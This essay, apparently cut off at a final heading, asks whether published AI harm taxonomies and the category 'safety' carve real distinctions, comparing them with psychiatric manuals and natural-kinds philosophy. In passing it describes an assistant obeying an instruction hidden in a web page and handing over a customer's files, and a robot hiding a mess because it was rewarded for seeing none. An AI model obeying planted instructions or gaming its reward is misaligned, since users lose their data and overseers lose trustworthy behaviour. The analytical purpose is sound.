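# Do the Categories Used to Organise AI Harms Carve Real Distinctions?

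## The question and the terms it needs

An AI harm taxonomy is a published list of categories for sorting the harms, hazards or risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers test their models against these lists, and governments base rules and incident records on them. Many of the lists group very different failures under "safety". Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it reflects structure in the world and not only the interests of the people who sort. It is an open question whether "safety", or any category under it, comes close to being a natural kind. Psychiatrists have argued for decades over a very similar question about their diagnoses.

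Suppose an AI assistant produces three bad outputs. It gives a nurse a drug dose for a small child that is ten times the correct one. It uses an ethnic slur in a reply to a customer. And it writes a login script for a shop's website that pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query, so an attacker can get in without a password by typing a fragment of query code into the password box. The company that runs the assistant could log all three as "safety failures".

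The wrong dose is a factual error, meaning that the assistant states something false as if it were true, whatever the cause. This is also called misinformation or hallucination, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as inaccurate or misleading information that a system presents as factual. The slur is a case of offensiveness, meaning output that insults, demeans or stereotypes people, or is obscene. The login script is a case of insecurity, a word with two senses. "Safety" is an umbrella term when it covers all of these.

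### Two questions that people run together

The first question is whether the wrong dose, the slur and the login script, all classed as AI harms, have anything in common beyond being unwanted. The second is whether the cases within each category are alike enough that a lesson from one applies to another. For example, the wrong dose and a wrong date in a history essay are both factual errors, but would a lesson from the first apply to the second?

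A broad category can be real when its subcategories are not, and vice versa. Burns and falls are real kinds of accident, though little connects them as "household accidents" except where they happen. With the assistant, the reverse may be true. A single underlying fault may produce both wrong doses and slurs, much as one infection can give one patient a rash and another a cough. The broad category would then be real, but its subcategories would divide a single thing. So evidence that people can easily tell a slur from a wrong dose doesn't support the broad category, and if the two rise and fall together, that doesn't support the distinction between them.

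The usual definitions of safety do not settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and that covers all three outputs. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that AI researchers use "safety" in many senses. Some mean preventing accidents, and others mean alignment, the attempt to steer systems toward human values and goals. Khlaaf prefers the engineers' sense, which is preventing a system from harming its surroundings. Both this definition and the one from Bengio and colleagues group failures by their consequences, so they can put failures that need different fixes in the same category.

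### Harm, hazard and risk

These definitions depend on what counts as harm. ISO 12100, an international standard for the safety of machinery, defines harm as actual injury or damage, and a hazard as a potential source of it, such as a hot surface. In a hazardous situation, a person is exposed to the hazard. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies these terms to robots that run on language models. They also fit the nurse's case well. The wrong figure is the hazard, the nurse and the child are in the hazardous situation while the nurse prepares the syringe, and the overdose is the harm. If a pharmacist catches the mistake, the hazard existed but caused no harm.

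Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is a language model whose text encodes bias in ways that hurt some groups more than others. Its severity is "critical" and its likelihood is "occasional", which means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. The same hazard can carry very different risks in different settings. For example, a wrong drug dose will probably hurt nobody if it is given as an answer in a pub quiz. Khlaaf is critical of works that try to collect every possible harm of machine learning, because they leave out how likely each harm is in a particular setting.

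Writers disagree about what sort of thing a hazard is. Khlaaf treats it as a condition, so the assistant's tendency to misstate doses is a hazard even when nobody asks about medicine. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an event or activity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that their systems are safe, uses "hazard" for the source of harm and "hazardous event" for what happens. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), call an event an AI incident if it leads to actual harm and an AI hazard if it plausibly could. Near misses therefore count as hazards. But their definition also includes a "circumstance", and a note to it mentions elements of a system's design and training, so some standing conditions count as hazards too.

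The slur fits the machinery chain badly. If an insult is itself a harm, the harm occurs as soon as the customer reads it. If only bodily injury counts, the slur may never cause harm. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers deal with physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, but they put hate speech under breaches of fundamental rights, in the same clause as misinformation. This is a little odd, because an overdose resulting from the wrong figure is an injury to health, while the figure itself, treated as misinformation, belongs in the same clause as the slur. If a thief uses the login script to steal money, that is harm to property.

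Published taxonomies often mix these levels. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) criticises a Microsoft taxonomy for including "inadequate fail-safes" among its harms. The paper's own definition of risks, "negative impacts that will occur", is imprecise because it omits probability. But the criticism is fair, because a missing fail-safe doesn't injure anyone by itself, and listing both "insecure code" and "stolen data" can lead to counting a single chain of events twice.

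### What a taxonomy sorts

Harm and hazard are different points in a causal chain. Taxonomies can also differ in whether they classify outputs, models, events or causes. The causes in this table are only possible ones.

| | Output | Model | Event | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | A sentence with a false number in it | A tendency to misstate doses | A child receives an overdose | A mistake in the training data |
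| Slur | A reply with the word in it | A readiness to use slurs | A customer reads the insult | A user who goaded the assistant |
| Login script | A script with a flawed query | A habit of writing exploitable code | A thief enters the shop's database | Careless examples in the training data |

A category may be sound when harms are sorted by one property and useless when they are sorted by another. Bengio and colleagues sort by cause, separating malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, from malicious use, in which somebody sets out to do harm with it. An assistant might use a slur unprompted, or a user might coax it into writing the same slur in order to harass someone. These cases share an entry in a list of outputs but have separate entries in a list of causes, and the two lists do not contradict each other.

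Engineers divide the causal column further. Khlaaf, following an international software standard, distinguishes errors, faults and failures. An error is a wrong state of the system, or a human action, that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the form the error takes in the software. A failure occurs when the system cannot do its job, or cannot do it within its limits. In the third output, the error is the assistant's mistake in composing the query. The fault is the flawed line in the script, which can remain there for years without causing harm. The failure occurs when the website admits someone who has no password.

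### Two senses of insecurity

*Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the risk that a model writes insecure code from the risk that attackers manipulate the model itself. The login script is insecure output because attackers can exploit the code the assistant wrote. If someone instead hides an instruction in a web page, and the assistant reads the page and hands over a customer's files, the assistant is an insecure system. An assistant that is hard to manipulate could still write insecure code.

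The two can also overlap, for example when an attacker tampers with a model so that it writes exploitable code. Ji and colleagues describe a slower route, in which insecure code from today's models ends up in public repositories and then in the training data of later models.

Whether a failure counts as one of safety or security depends on which system one is considering. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from the world, often from deliberate attackers. By this definition, the login script is a safety failure of the assistant and a security failure of the shop's website, so it is awkward to place in a list with separate headings for safety and security. The hidden instruction in the web page exposes a security failure of the assistant.

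### Reliability, validity and utility

The psychiatric literature repeatedly uses three standards for judging a category. One is reliability, the degree to which different people, or the same person on two occasions, put the same case in the same category. If two reviewers read the assistant's log separately and mark the same replies as offensive, they are using the category reliably, regardless of what offensiveness actually is.

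Validity is the degree to which a category corresponds to something real beyond that agreement. Rodríguez Puente (2026), in *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, describes it as contested, with no widely accepted definition. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, treat validity as all-or-nothing and hold that a category based on symptoms alone is valid only if a natural boundary separates it from its neighbours. *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity* notes that psychiatrists often slide from calling a category "validated", meaning that evidence supports it, to calling it "valid", meaning that it is real.

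Utility is how well a category serves the purpose people use it for. Kendell and Jablensky say a diagnosis has utility if it provides nontrivial information about the likely course of the illness and its response to treatment, or testable claims about what is correlated with it. Utility comes in degrees and varies with the user. For example, they say the concept of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer.

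A category can have any one of these without the other two. In a single day's log from the assistant, "replies with an even number of words" is a reliable category because anyone can count, but the replies in it share nothing else, and the category helps nobody. "Replies that need a second look" may be very useful to a small team with an hour to spare, even if two reviewers choose different replies and the ones they choose have nothing in common. If one corrupted document in the training data caused twenty replies scattered through the log, those twenty are a real group because they share a cause. But no reviewer could pick them out by reading, and the grouping is useless until somebody finds the document.

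That last case seems to break a rule in *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, a review of psychiatric classification, that reliability sets a ceiling on validity, so low reliability means low validity. The rule is right about labels, because if reviewers cannot agree on which replies belong to the group, their labels cannot identify it well. But their disagreement does not show that there is no group. Under the review's rule, high reliability does not guarantee high validity either.

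### The DSM and the ICD

Psychiatrists borrowed much of this vocabulary from the theory of psychological testing and have used it mostly to argue about two manuals. The American Psychiatric Association published the first edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) in 1952, with 106 disorders in 130 pages, and the current version, DSM-5-TR, in 2022. The World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD) covers all of medicine, and its eleventh edition, ICD-11, which took effect in January 2022, has one chapter on mental disorders. Both manuals give each disorder a name, a code and a description. A DSM entry often requires a patient to meet a certain number of criteria, such as five of nine, for a set length of time. The ICD leaves more to the clinician's judgement.

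Clinicians use the manuals to diagnose patients and to discuss diagnoses with one another. Researchers use them to choose study subjects, and American hospitals and insurers may require a DSM diagnosis for every patient with a mental disorder. The manuals' stated aims are practical. According to *Classification in Psychiatry*, the psychiatric chapter of ICD-10 is intended for "general clinical, educational and service use", and the highest priority of DSM-IV-TR is to provide a helpful guide for clinical practice.

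Both manuals grew out of attempts at counting, the ICD from an 1893 list of causes of death and the DSM from census and hospital statistics. The United States census of 1840 had a single category for mental disorder, "idiocy/insanity". Three years later the American Statistical Association protested to Congress about glaring errors in the results. In many towns, census takers had marked every African American resident as insane.

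The later history is relevant to AI because psychiatrists had to sort cases by their outward signs, mostly without knowing the causes, and people who log AI failures are often in the same position. DSM-III, the 1980 edition, introduced explicit diagnostic criteria. Kendell and Jablensky credit such criteria with dramatically improving reliability, at least in research settings, and say this success shifted attention to validity. They accept Down's syndrome, with its extra chromosome, as a valid category, and consider schizophrenia useful but not shown to be valid. Robert Spitzer, the principal architect of DSM-III, had treated usefulness and validity as nearly the same, writing of "clinical utility (validity)".

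Kendell and Jablensky also describe reification, the habit of treating a working category as if it were a discovered thing. Once a diagnosis is in general use, people start to use it to explain a patient's symptoms. DSM-IV stated that it did not assume each disorder was a completely discrete entity, but Kendell and Jablensky think that the official listing, with its precise definitions, encouraged the habit. The same edition acknowledged that no definition adequately fixes the boundaries of "mental disorder" itself. Psychiatry has therefore faced both the question about the umbrella term and the question about the categories under it.

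But psychiatry and AI taxonomies classify very different things. Psychiatrists classify conditions that people have, while AI taxonomies classify outputs, events or models, and engineers make the models. A psychiatric condition lasts for some time in one person, who is usually the one suffering from it. When an assistant gives the wrong dose for a child, the error takes one sentence, and the child suffers rather than the assistant. The model, with its lasting tendencies, is the closest equivalent to a patient, while a single output is more like one remark in a consultation. Lessons from the DSM should therefore apply best to categories of models. A register of industrial accidents may be a better comparison for categories of events.

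Engineers can also run experiments on a model that no ethics board would let a psychiatrist run on a patient. They can copy it and ask it the same question ten thousand times, or train one copy to write exploitable code while leaving the other unchanged. Psychiatrists have had to investigate shared causes through family studies and long follow-ups, but engineers can test some of these questions directly in models. The drawback is that models change. People were ill before anyone classified their illnesses, whereas a developer can retire a model after a year and train its successor using a list of harm categories. If the new model then keeps slurs and exploitable code separate, the separation may come from training on that list rather than from an underlying difference between the harms.

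## How existing taxonomies sort AI harms

A list of AI harms can be sorted by the content of an output, the cause of a failure, the user's intent, the victim, or the severity of the harm. Logicians call the basis for sorting the principle of division. Each case should have one place if the compilers keep to one principle, but it can have two places or none if they change principle from heading to heading.

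Most AI harm taxonomies define some categories by the harm alone and others partly by its cause, in part because of how the taxonomies developed. The DSM, a manual of psychiatric diagnoses, mixes its categories in a similar way. It defines major depression by its symptoms, but a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder also requires a traumatic event. After an assault, a patient can meet the criteria for both.

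### How three failures came under one word

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) uses the word "safety" narrowly. It covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a machine learning system. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase while crossing a room, or cover up a mess because its designers rewarded it for seeing none. It mentions fairness, privacy, security and abuse as related topics outside its scope. By this definition, the wrong dose might have been an accident, but an attack on the assistant would not.

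Five years later, Askell, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed a single goal for an assistant, to be helpful, honest and harmless. All three outputs fall short of that goal, but each fails a different part of it. The wrong dose is a failure of honesty, which Askell and colleagues took to include accuracy. The slur is a failure of harmlessness. The login script, a poor answer to a reasonable request, looks most like a failure of helpfulness.

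In the same year Weidinger, Mellor, Rauh and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*, listed 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity, information hazards such as leaked private data, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and a last group for automation, access and the environment. Their shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models* (2022), kept the six areas and separated observed risks from anticipated ones. Slurs and false statements now appeared on the same list, though its title used the word "risks" rather than "safety". The entry on code covered people who use a model to write malware, so the list still did not cover the login script.

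Exploitable code was added to "safety" separately. In December 2023 Meta released Purple Llama, a package of "trust and safety" tools. It included Llama Guard, a model that screens conversations for dangerous or offensive content, and *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt et al., 2023), a test of how often models suggest insecure code. None of these works argues that slurs and insecure code are alike. These failures seem to have been grouped because the same teams had to deal with all of them before a release. Use of the word "safety" has shifted since. MLCommons, an industry consortium, called version 0.5 of its test an "AI Safety Benchmark" and version 1.0 an "AI Risk and Reliability Benchmark".

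### Lists of consequences

Shelby, Rismani, Henne and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and sorted harms by what people suffer. Representational harms demean, stereotype or leave out a social group. Allocative harms deprive people of money or opportunities, such as a loan or a job. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Interpersonal harms include lost privacy and damaged health, and social system harms affect a whole society, for example through misinformation. The slur fits well as a representational harm. The wrong dose fits two types, since an injury to a child is an interpersonal harm and misinformation is a social system harm.

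*ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating AI harms, adopts these types but also analyses bias as a source of harm, on the grounds that preventing harm requires understanding its origins. A list of consequences doesn't show what caused them. For example, two children may suffer the same overdose, one because of a mistake in the training data and the other because a nurse misread a correct answer.

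Hoffmann and Frase (2023) also sort by consequence in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a framework they wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It first divides harm into tangible harm, which is material, such as a broken arm or lost income, and intangible harm, such as psychological harm or a damaged reputation. Intangible harm may have visible effects, but nobody can observe the harm itself. In their example, a child who watches a violent video may come to harm whether or not the child cries. Hoffmann and Frase make the split because people agree more readily about tangible harms. That should produce cleaner records, but the split rests on how readily observers agree, and tangible harms such as a broken arm and a dented car have little else in common.

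The categories below the split include financial loss, harm to physical health, "detrimental content" and violations of privacy. Users can add their own, and an "Other" category covers the rest. The framework also separates harm events, in which harm occurred, from harm issues, in which harm could reasonably have occurred. The login script is a harm issue until a thief uses it and causes a financial loss, which makes it a harm event.

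One incident can involve several harms. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Dutch tax authority system that wrongly accused thousands of families of child benefit fraud. The resulting debts were a tangible harm, while the disproportionate accusations against immigrant families count as bias, an intangible harm. So each harm may fit only one category even though an incident can fit several.

Other lists give more weight to the victim. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) presents a taxonomy of harms to children that separates harm to an individual child from harm to children who never used the system, such as those who appear in synthetic images. It argues for a finer division because the severity of sexual content depends on the child's stage of development and on unequal power, both of which a list sorted by content alone would miss.

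### Lists of contents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists twelve risks of generative AI in its 2024 document NIST AI 600-1. Some are kinds of content, such as "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination, and "dangerous, violent, or hateful content". Others include a consequence (environmental impacts), an area of law (intellectual property) and a part of the supply chain ("value chain and component integration"). NIST puts the twelve in alphabetical order, which suits a list with no single organising principle. The login script has no obvious place in the list, because "information security" covers hackers who use AI and attacks on AI systems, but not exploitable code that a model writes for a well-meaning shopkeeper.

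AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, measures how chat systems respond to prompts designed to draw out bad answers. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve hazards. Four are kinds of crime: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight are hate, defamation, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, breaches of privacy, breaches of intellectual property, and specialized advice. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the test covers only hazards that arise directly from the content of a response. It leaves out bias, which takes a longer context or repeated exchanges to show.

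Even so, the headings follow different principles. "Violent crimes" refers to what a user might later do, "suicide and self-harm" to who might suffer, and "defamation" to a legal wrong. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) quotes Peter Mattson of MLCommons, whose explanation of product safety as hazards from users or hazards to users already uses two principles, the actor and the victim.

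The wrong dose belongs under specialized advice, which covers health, finance, law and elections. This heading concerns the type of advice, not its accuracy. A correct dose could also belong there if it was given too confidently to somebody who should see a doctor. AILuminate has no category for factual error as such, so a wrong date in a history essay has no heading. It also has no category for exploitable code. MLCommons runs a second test for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but it uses the same twelve hazards. In that test, insecurity, meaning that a system can be attacked, is a route to the hazards rather than a hazard itself.

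Engineers have also redrawn this list for reasons that have little to do with harm. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reduces the twelve hazards to seven categories so that a small program can flag bad prompts on an ordinary computer. It merges hazards if there was too little public training data for one of them alone or if the same textual features identified both. It merges hate with defamation because both attack an identifiable target, and privacy with intellectual property because both concern information that should not leak. It keeps self-harm separate, even though training data was scarce, because its signals did not combine cleanly with any others. These are good reasons for building a classifier, but they would change if somebody published a larger dataset, whereas a boundary between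 natural kinds would not depend on the data available.

### Two lists at MIT

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiles lists of AI risks published by others. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, report 1,725 risks from 74 documents. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, in August 2024, had about 770 categories from 43 documents. The nine documents added in December 2025 sort risks in largely different ways. One sorts them by the user's intent, the scientific field and what is affected. Another separates risks inherent in a model from malicious uses, and a third lists research challenges.

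The repository has two taxonomies of its own because its compilers could not fit the published lists into one. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain in *The AI Risk Repository*, an earlier version of the paper, that some lists contained broad causes and others contained hazards or harms. An entry such as "diffusion of responsibility" did not map to one such as "noisy training data". So they built a causal taxonomy for the first kind of list and a domain taxonomy for the second.

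The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by its cause (a human, an AI system or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each risk gets exactly one label in each category, which requires the option "other". Slattery and colleagues attributed 42% of the coded risks to AI systems, 38% to human decisions and about a fifth to "other".

By these questions the wrong dose, an unprompted slur and the login script are identical. An AI system caused each one, unintentionally, after deployment.

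The domain taxonomy grew out of the six areas of Weidinger and colleagues and now has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The sorting principle changes from one domain to the next. "Misinformation" is a kind of content, "malicious actors and misuse" is an intent, "human-computer interaction" is a relationship, and "socioeconomic and environmental harm" is a consequence. A false claim about a vaccine belongs under misinformation if it is accidental, but under malicious actors if it is part of a propaganda campaign. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains are not mutually exclusive and that they have not tested whether outsiders can apply the categories consistently.

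"Safety" is one of seven domains here, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", rather than an umbrella term. The domain includes AI systems that pursue their own goals, unreliable systems and risks from several systems interacting. Toxic content, security vulnerabilities and false information are in other domains. Most of what this report has called safety failures therefore falls outside the safety domain in the largest collection of AI risks.

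The earlier version of the paper covered 65 taxonomies. False or misleading information appeared in 37% of them, security vulnerabilities in AI systems in 37%, and toxic content in 33%. The average taxonomy included 8 of the 24 subdomains. Listing all three failures together is therefore less common than it appears from the best-known lists.

The overlaps between these domains make it hard to map other taxonomies onto them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derives a taxonomy from Reddit comments and compares it with MIT's. Its category for malware written with AI corresponds to two MIT subdomains, security vulnerabilities in AI systems and dangerous capabilities. The first match mixes attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. The numbering can also cause confusion, because subdomain 4.2 is fraud on the MIT AI Risk Repository's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, but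 cyberattacks and weapons in the journal article.

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* applies several schemes to its records instead of choosing one. They include the CSET scheme, both MIT taxonomies, and Goals, Methods, and Failures, which covers the technical and process factors behind an incident. One crash can then be classified independently by harm, domain and technical cause.

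### Lists by intent and scale

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are reliability problems and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Intent separates malicious use from malfunctions, but systemic risks depend on scale, because Bengio and colleagues define them as resulting from widespread deployment across society. A malfunction in a system that millions of people use could also meet that definition.

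Bengio and colleagues' treatment of reliability is unusual because it groups false information, flawed code and misleading medical advice together. It treats the wrong dose and the login script as the same sort of failure, in which a system does not work as intended. They add that flawed code can create vulnerabilities and refer readers to the chapter on cyberattacks. A box beside the reliability problems covers deliberate attacks on AI systems and includes a similar cross-reference.

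The slur has no clear place. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Nothing about offensive output changed between editions, but the editors narrowed their scope after consultation, partly because they expect other bodies, including a United Nations panel, to cover the rest.

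The European Union also uses the term "systemic risk", but for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice for developers of these models, published in July 2025, contains two lists. The first, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes as a set of risk types, covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It groups risks by what could be harmed, and developers use it to identify risks from their own models. The second list names four risks that every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. These risks are included for their severity, and they mix weapons, capabilities and a relation between people and machines.

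Early drafts of the code also listed infringements of fundamental rights as a systemic risk, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, but they are not among the final four. A single wrong dose or slur is far too small for either list, although a model that misstated doses in thousands of hospitals could count as a risk to public health.

### Filing the three outputs

The table below classifies the three outputs, assuming that the child received the overdose, the customer read the unprompted slur, and a thief used the flawed script to steal money. Some entries are judgement calls, because the schemes were not written with these cases in mind.

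| Scheme | Main principle | Wrong dose | Slur | Login script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | What people suffer | Two places: damaged health, misinformation | Representational harm | No entry for code; privacy, if the thief copies customer records |
| CSET framework | Consequence, and whether others can observe it | Tangible: physical health | Intangible: detrimental content | Tangible: financial loss |
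| NIST AI 600-1 | Mixed | Confabulation | Hateful content, perhaps also harmful bias | No clear place |
| AILuminate | Mostly content of the response | Specialized advice (health) | Hate | No place |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Cause, intent and timing | AI, unintentional, after deployment | The same | The same |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Mixed | Three places: false information, lack of capability, overreliance | Toxic content, perhaps also misrepresentation | Lack of capability; security vulnerabilities only by a stretch |
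| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Intent, then scale | Malfunction: reliability | No clear place | Malfunction: reliability |
| EU Code of Practice | Severity, then interest or capability | None, unless on a large scale | None, unless on a large scale | None; the cyber entry concerns the ability to attack |

Only the MIT causal taxonomy puts all three outputs together. It doesn't sort outputs by what was wrong with them, so a badly translated menu would go in the same place. The other lists don't agree on which two belong together. The International AI Safety Report pairs the dose with the script, while AILuminate has headings for the dose and the slur but none for the script. This disagreement is only weak evidence against the umbrella category, since people with different purposes can divide a real group differently. But it means nobody can defend the category by pointing to the structure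 of the lists.

The login script is the hardest to place, because a user of the NIST and MIT lists has to either classify exploitable code as poor work or wait and classify it by what a thief does with it. An insecure system, such as an assistant that obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, is easier to place because both lists have an entry for attacks on AI.

### A claim to have separated 66 harms

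Most of these compilers accept some overlap between categories, but Khan and Prithula (2026) say they designed theirs for "mutual exclusiveness, orthogonality" and completeness. Their paper, *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, lists more than 66 types of harm in eleven categories. The top level divides harms by victim into "endo-human" harms, which affect individuals, and "exo-human" harms, which affect systems such as companies, infrastructure and the environment.

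Khan and Prithula tested the categories by removing them one at a time. They considered a category orthogonal if some morally important harms could not be expressed without it, and every category met this criterion.

But this test can only show that no category is redundant, not that the categories are mutually exclusive, which would require that no harm belongs to more than one. "Injuries at work" and "injuries to the hand" would both pass, because each covers cases the other misses, yet a finger cut at work belongs in both.

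The two properties also conflict if "orthogonal" has its usual statistical meaning, that a case's membership of A is uncorrelated with its membership of B. For yes-or-no categories, this requires P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). If the categories are mutually exclusive, P(A and B) is zero, so the equation holds only if at least one category has probability zero. Khan and Prithula avoid the contradiction by calling a category orthogonal if it passes the removal test, so they use the word to mean little more than "not redundant".

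Khan and Prithula's list contains overlaps. "Fraud, counterfeit, embezzlement" is an economic and corporate harm, while "fraud, scams, or financial exploitation" is a financial harm to individuals. Political oppression and loss of employment each appear twice. Distinguishing these entries by victim would separate some cases, but not a fraud that ruins both a family business and the family. A larger problem is that the entry "AI and automation harm" names a cause, so almost every case in a taxonomy of AI harms could go there.

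The wrong dose fits at least three categories: bodily injury, health harm, and AI and automation harm. The slur has no category of its own. The nearest are mental health harm, public shaming and algorithmic discrimination, the last of which the list classes as a financial or occupational harm. The login script could go under exposure to cyberattack, loss of business data or loss of money.

Khan and Prithula's other support for the list doesn't bear on whether its categories are distinct. They say that the list accommodates all the harms in a collection of more than 1,500 incidents, which would be evidence that it is complete. They also rated how directly each of eleven ethical theories condemns each category, and found moderate or strong consensus for every category. But the fact that most theories condemn both physical injury and financial loss doesn't show whether the two are separate.

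### Merging categories by their names

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method. They wanted models to refuse dangerous requests more supportively, and first needed a common set of risk categories. They combined the finest-grained labels from 16 safety benchmarks, containing 54,109 prompts in total, with the labels of three taxonomies: AILuminate, its version 0.5 predecessor and Llama Guard.

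Barmina and colleagues used a language model to turn each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. They compressed each list to five numbers, grouped the labels into dense clusters, and set aside stray labels as noise. They tried 672 combinations of settings and then named each cluster after its most characteristic word or phrase.

Some of the 17 resulting clusters look familiar, such as suicide and self-harm, weapons, and "hate, stereotyping and harassment". Others are just called "Harm", "Illegal" and "Advice". No cluster covers factual error, although "Disinformation" and "Deception" are close in wording. The cluster nearest to the login script is "Malware and Cybercrime", which suggests a criminal user rather than a careless assistant.

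Barmina and colleagues aimed for 15 to 20 clusters because earlier taxonomies had roughly that many. They also preferred settings with little noise and a structure that matched existing taxonomies, and they inspected the candidates by eye. These choices are reasonable for their purpose, which was to find five areas where psychological techniques might help. But any resemblance to earlier lists is partly a result of the selection, so the clustering doesn't independently confirm that AI harms fall into about 17 kinds.

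More importantly, the procedure compared only labels, not how models fail. Labels for medical and legal advice are close in wording, but a model might give sound legal advice and dangerous medical advice. Slattery and colleagues describe the general problem with a term from psychology, the "jingle-jangle" fallacies, in which people use one name for different things or different names for one thing. In AI taxonomies, "privacy" can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government watches its citizens. Comparing labels would group these two together, and it could separate two failures that have the same cause but different names.

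The labels are not independent of each other either. AILuminate grew out of version 0.5, and benchmark designers read and borrow from each other's lists. If ten lists contain "hate speech" because nine copied the first, the dense cluster around that phrase only reflects the copying. To find out whether two failures are of the same kind, researchers have to examine the failures themselves, for example by checking whether models that make more factual errors also write more exploitable code.

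## What makes a category real

Comparing the failures themselves, and not just their names, requires a standard for when two failures are of the same kind. Philosophers have proposed several. The strictest count little besides chemical elements and fundamental particles as real categories, and the umbrella category "safety" does not meet them. Under the looser standards, whether a category is real depends on how models behave.

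### White things, emeralds and dirt

John Stuart Mill noticed in the nineteenth century that the members of some categories share far more than the properties that define them. White objects have nothing in common except whiteness and whatever follows from it, but samples of sulphur share a colour, a melting point, a smell when they burn and many other properties, and chemists keep finding more. Mill called groups like sulphur real kinds and thought that their shared properties had to be inexhaustible. Charles Sanders Peirce thought this requirement was too strict. Khalidi (2015) reports in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* that Peirce would accept a class whose members shared just one lasting and distinctive property beyond the one that defines it.

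Nelson Goodman later showed that past observations cannot pick out the good categories by themselves. Suppose "grue" describes anything that is green if first examined before 2050, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations predict different colours for emeralds first examined from 2050 onwards. Goodman called "green" projectible and "grue" not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), W. V. Quine explained the difference by similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if "grue" covers both pairs. Quine thought that evolution had given people a rough sense of which similarities matter, and that science corrects it. For example, things of the same colour seem alike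 to people but have no deep similarity. A reviewer may likewise react badly to both a slur and a wrong dose in an AI's output, but the two could be similar only in a shallow way.

As a working definition, Khalidi calls a predicate P projectible relative to a predicate Q if and only if one can legitimately infer, by induction, from "x is P" to "x is Q". A category can therefore be projectible to some properties and not to others. For example, knowing that a stone is an emerald supports the guess that it is green, but not that it is oval. Projectibility also comes in degrees, and is greater when the inferences have fewer exceptions and cover more properties. Gold does well in both respects. Anyone who knows that a sample is gold can infer its melting point (1,337 kelvin), density and electrical conductivity.

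Dirt, another of Khalidi's examples, is a poor candidate for a real category. Sand, oil and soot can all be dirt, soap will not remove every kind of it, and what counts as dirt changes with the setting. Perhaps all dirt has in common is that it is unwanted material, which is more or less what the word means. The umbrella category looks very similar. A wrong dose, a slur and an exploitable login script are all outputs that somebody did not want, but that is why they were listed. To be a better category than dirt, the umbrella needs at least one further property that its members share and most other outputs lack.

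### Hidden essences

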